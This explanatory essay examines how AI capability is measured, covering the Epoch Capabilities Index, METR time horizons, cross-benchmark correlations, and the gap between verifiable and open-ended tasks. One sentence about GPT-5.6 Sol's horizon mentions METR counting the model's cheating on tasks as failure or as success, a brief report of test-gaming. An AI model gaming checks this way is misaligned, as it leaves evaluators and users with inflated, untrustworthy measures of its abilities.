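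The fixed task avoids the problem of developers choosing what to submit, and because only human time counts, an agent's overnight work doesn't add to the participant's total. But the 1.8 figure compares two AI models. It doesn't measure how much Fable 5 speeds up someone who would otherwise have no AI, and that speedup could be much larger. It also doesn't mean that a company that switched models would produce 1.8 times as much research, since researchers also spend time choosing problems, waiting for experiments and persuading colleagues.

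In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means that across the whole job, six people with the agents are worth at least ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But such answers are weak evidence of the size of the effect, because the developers in METR's first trial were mistakenly confident that AI was helping them.

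The amount of work agents do is no better a guide. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. The same researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. An agent that runs all day and produces something nobody uses still raises both figures, and it takes up the time of whoever has to read the result.

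## How far the metrics indicate general capability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a coding score or a time horizon is some evidence of general ability. It is weaker evidence of ability at open-ended work, which developers find harder to train for and to measure. No existing scale measures how many times more capable one model is than another.

### What "general" could mean

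General capability could mean a common factor that raises a model's scores on many unlike tests, as general intelligence seems to do in people. To show that such a factor exists, researchers need results from many models on many different tests. Models that do better on one test should also do better on the rest, even when compared with models of similar age and size.

"General" could also mean capable across many domains. An average score doesn't measure this, because a model that scores 95% in programming and 5% in reading technical drawings has the same average as one that scores 50% in both. Measuring breadth requires a separate score for each domain, including ones that developers have little reason to train for.

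In the strictest sense, general capability means success on new kinds of task. A developer could train a model in fifty domains one by one, and it might still fail in the fifty-first. Only tasks that the developer could not have prepared for would reveal this. *AI Measurement Science* points out that average accuracy on a benchmark dataset is weak evidence of how a model's abilities carry over to anything else.

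### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The best-known attempt to measure a common factor is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one version of which used 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Averaging the scores would not work, because models take different tests and old tests saturate.

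Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI combines them in the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.

Take two benchmarks to which Epoch AI assigns the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For GPT-5 on ARC-AGI, the slope times the difference is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, so the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.97)), or 72%. The other combinations work the same way:

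| Model | Capability | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 20-point difference in capability corresponds to about 37 percentage points on WeirdML and 69 on ARC-AGI, so someone who looked only at ARC-AGI would see a much larger improvement. Which test is harder also depends on the model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and GPT-5 should do the reverse.

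Epoch AI knows the scores and has to infer the capabilities from them. If a model scored 75% on both benchmarks, its WeirdML score would imply a capability of about 159, but its ARC-AGI score would imply only 151. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate is much closer to 151, because ARC-AGI is steeper and a steeper benchmark gives a more precise estimate of capability. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard.

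Each ECI estimate has a 90% interval, except those for the two anchor models, whose values are fixed by definition. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the current method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how weak or strong the model is.

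### What the index assumes

A single number per model is a strong simplification. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra leads the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Astra scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra does as well on those benchmarks as expected for a model with an overall index of 170. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores corresponds to about five months of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and Astra. The gap is small enough that the overall index is still useful, but the index can mislead a company that wants a model only for programming.

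The index also assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. It is not obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and long coding jobs should all behave this way, and some benchmarks fit the curve better than others.

Developers may also choose to publish the results that flatter their models, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It can do less about developers who optimize for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are. Conversely, a highly specialized model can get a low index score despite being excellent in its field.

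METR has its own index, called MCI, in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The update covers abilities relevant to AI research, whereas Epoch AI looks for diverse, widely used benchmarks. A value on one index therefore can't be read as a value on the other.

### Correlations and the calendar

Several studies have found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor much like the one in human test scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks.

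These impressive figures partly reflect the range of models included. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer and larger models likewise tend to be better at nearly everything, whether or not the skills are related.

The effect can be large. Suppose two benchmark scores both rise over the years, and this shared trend gives each a standard deviation of 10 points across the models in the sample. Each score also varies by 5 points for reasons unrelated to the other. The correlation is then

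10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8

although, among models released in the same month, doing well on one test says nothing about the other.

A fairer check is to correlate scores among models of about the same age and size, or to subtract the score that each model's age and size would predict and correlate what remains. Among contemporary models, the correlation between two tests can be very low. Huang and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.07 between understanding code and finding one of several similar passages in a long text. Copying the right passage is a narrow skill, so this result doesn't refute a common factor, but it shows that a strong overall correlation doesn't guarantee a strong one between any particular pair of tests.

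Context windows, for example, grew until early 2024 while models improved at nearly everything, so window size would have looked like an excellent predictor of ability. Flagship windows have hardly changed since then, while coding scores and time horizons have risen sharply, so window size by itself now predicts almost nothing about ability.

### Predicting time horizons from other scores

If a common factor is real, the index should predict results on tests it doesn't include. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

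That rule has held up reasonably well. GPT-5 has an index of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1. GPT-6 Astra's index is 16 points higher, which is 3.2 doublings, so the rule predicts a horizon of about 33 hours. METR's estimate is about 40 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an index of 162, the rule predicts about 19 hours. This is within METR's interval for Sol when cheating counts as failure, and far below the estimate when cheating counts as success.

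Two correct predictions are a weak test of the index, and release date is again a good predictor too. Extending METR's recent trend from GPT-5 to September 2026 would also have given a fairly close estimate of Astra's time horizon, without any benchmark scores. The index is most useful if it can predict which of several models released at the same time will have the longest horizon.

One forecaster tried to do this in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, before METR had published results for either. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's method, ending up with ten that tested agents or hard reasoning, and then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight recent models. The line fitted GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well. Its prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's followers had guessed in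 a poll, but its prediction for Opus 4.6 was far above their guess of 7.9 hours.

Most of Opus 4.6's lead came from its very high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published the scores that suited them, and settled on time horizons of 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 hours for Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results, which made ARC-AGI-2 look easier than before and SWE-bench Pro harder. After a refit, Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led both with 11 hours.

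The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Codex changed even though the models had not. Each had only three or four benchmark scores, so its estimate depended heavily on how difficult those benchmarks seemed, and adding one more model was enough to change that. The forecaster's estimate of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 was lower than METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours, but well within METR's interval. An index based on so few scores can place a model within a factor of two or so, but it can't reliably be used to tell which of two rivals is ahead.

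### Whether "twice as capable" means anything

According to Epoch AI, the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On METR's chart, the same models improve exponentially. In an August 2026 essay on measuring AI capability, Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis has units of equal size.

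The similarity comes from the formulas. METR's curve depends on the difference between the logarithms of the model's horizon and the task's length, just as Epoch AI's depends on the difference between capability and difficulty. The logarithm of the horizon therefore corresponds to capability. Lewis finds that it rises almost linearly with the raw share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and that each extra 6 percentage points about doubles the horizon. Progress that looks steady on a chart of that share therefore looks explosive on a chart of the horizon in hours.

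Lewis objects that the size of a point on the ECI depends on the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves could fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis also shows that the spacing has little effect on the chart, since models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their original index values. But ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress, because if a company released a hundred tiny upgrades instead of one big one, the top rank would rise a hundred times as much.

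Time horizons have a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, but that doesn't mean the model is twice as capable. METR's corrected figures are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this small update would have added more capability than all progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how people solve problems more than how AI improves. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to multiply rather than grow by a fixed amount. A child can do a multiplication table in seconds but might need years of study before solving a doctoral exam question, while a mathematician does both quickly. If human time multiplies with every equal step in difficulty, a model that improves in equal steps will have an exponentially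 growing horizon.

One defence of time horizons is that hours at least mean something outside the test. Fithian describes horizons as expressing AI capabilities "in interpretable units", although the same analysis finds that equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for a model. A manager can picture a two-day job but not an index score of 166. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so a horizon is closer to economic value than a percentage on a test is. Lewis accepts some of this argument and thinks economic measures may be the least bad option.

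The two positions are compatible. There is evidence for the meaningful claim that one model can complete tasks twice as long as another can at a 50% success rate, but not for the claim that it is twice as capable. Ranking models, such as saying that Astra is better than GPT-5, also doesn't require a scale with equal units.

Claims about the speed of progress assume that each point on a scale represents the same amount of improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a consequential recent example. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress is measured in ECI points. If a recent point represented a quarter less improvement than an earlier one, the true speedup would be 1.5 times instead of 2. That is within METR's range, but it would considerably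 weaken the case that AI research is already self-reinforcing.

Such stretching is plausible. Both the ECI and time horizons began to rise faster in 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new reasoning tests also came out around then. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate strong and weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's task set similarly combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones. The apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and it would not explain why the horizon kept doubling so fast long after it had passed the length of the very short tasks.

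### Time horizons in other domains

METR's main chart covers mostly software tasks, so it can't show whether models are broadly capable. METR therefore extended the method to other domains in 2025 and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

The models of the time could do science questions, mathematics contests and programming problems that took people around an hour or more. Their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Progress on computer use was about as fast, so it was mainly behind by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Progress in self-driving was much slower, at well under one doubling a year.

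More recent extensions also show that the length of the time horizon depends on the test. Horizons estimated from WeirdML in early 2026 doubled about every five months, but they were almost four times as long as METR's. Both tests involve writing code, so even a narrower claim, such as "AI can do five-hour programming tasks", needs to name the test behind the five-hour figure.

Growth is similar in many domains, as one would expect from a strong common factor, but levels differ greatly, so the factor does not make a model equally good at everything. This evidence comes from domains that already had a benchmark with clear right answers, so we can infer little from it about work whose quality experts might disagree about.

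### Training on work that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, each attempt has to be scored. In programming, a computer can test thousands of attempts overnight. By contrast, Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A developer might wait a year for one result and still not know whether it came from a good idea or from luck.

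Coding benchmarks check a model's work with tests, the same kind of check used in its training. A model that learns to pass tests will therefore score higher on the benchmarks, even if it learns nothing about whether a feature is worth building. Some of what it learns, such as breaking a problem into steps and noticing when something has gone wrong, should still be useful elsewhere, but how much carries over is an empirical question.

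Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models work without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

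Hong and colleagues add that benchmark developers usually aim new tests at the limits of the latest models, not at human performance. A rapid rise in scores therefore shows that models have improved on their predecessors, but not necessarily that they are approaching the standard of a good employee.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but think changes in people and organizations will do more to determine when the effects arrive. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's move towards more creative evaluations was welcome and that the models' poor results on them were unsurprising.

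There is also a good case that training on checkable tasks improves more than those tasks, because models have become better at open-ended work too. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about a year, and METR's rating of AI-designed evaluations also improved. This broad improvement is what we would expect if a strong common factor affected performance across tasks, although developers may also have trained models on similar open-ended work.

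The common factor still leaves a lot unexplained. In Hong's test of office work, two models that nearly tie on the ECI performed very differently, so a company choosing between such models should try them on its own work.

It is harder to establish whether the gap between benchmark performance and performance on real work is growing than whether it exists. Measuring the gap as a ratio of horizons or a difference in scores brings back the problem of units, but measuring it as a delay in months avoids this. OpenAI's in-house results imply a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March 2026 and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. On METR's original tasks, the first models to exceed those horizons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The delay was thus about 13 months in March and 14 in October. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the delay was fairly constant.
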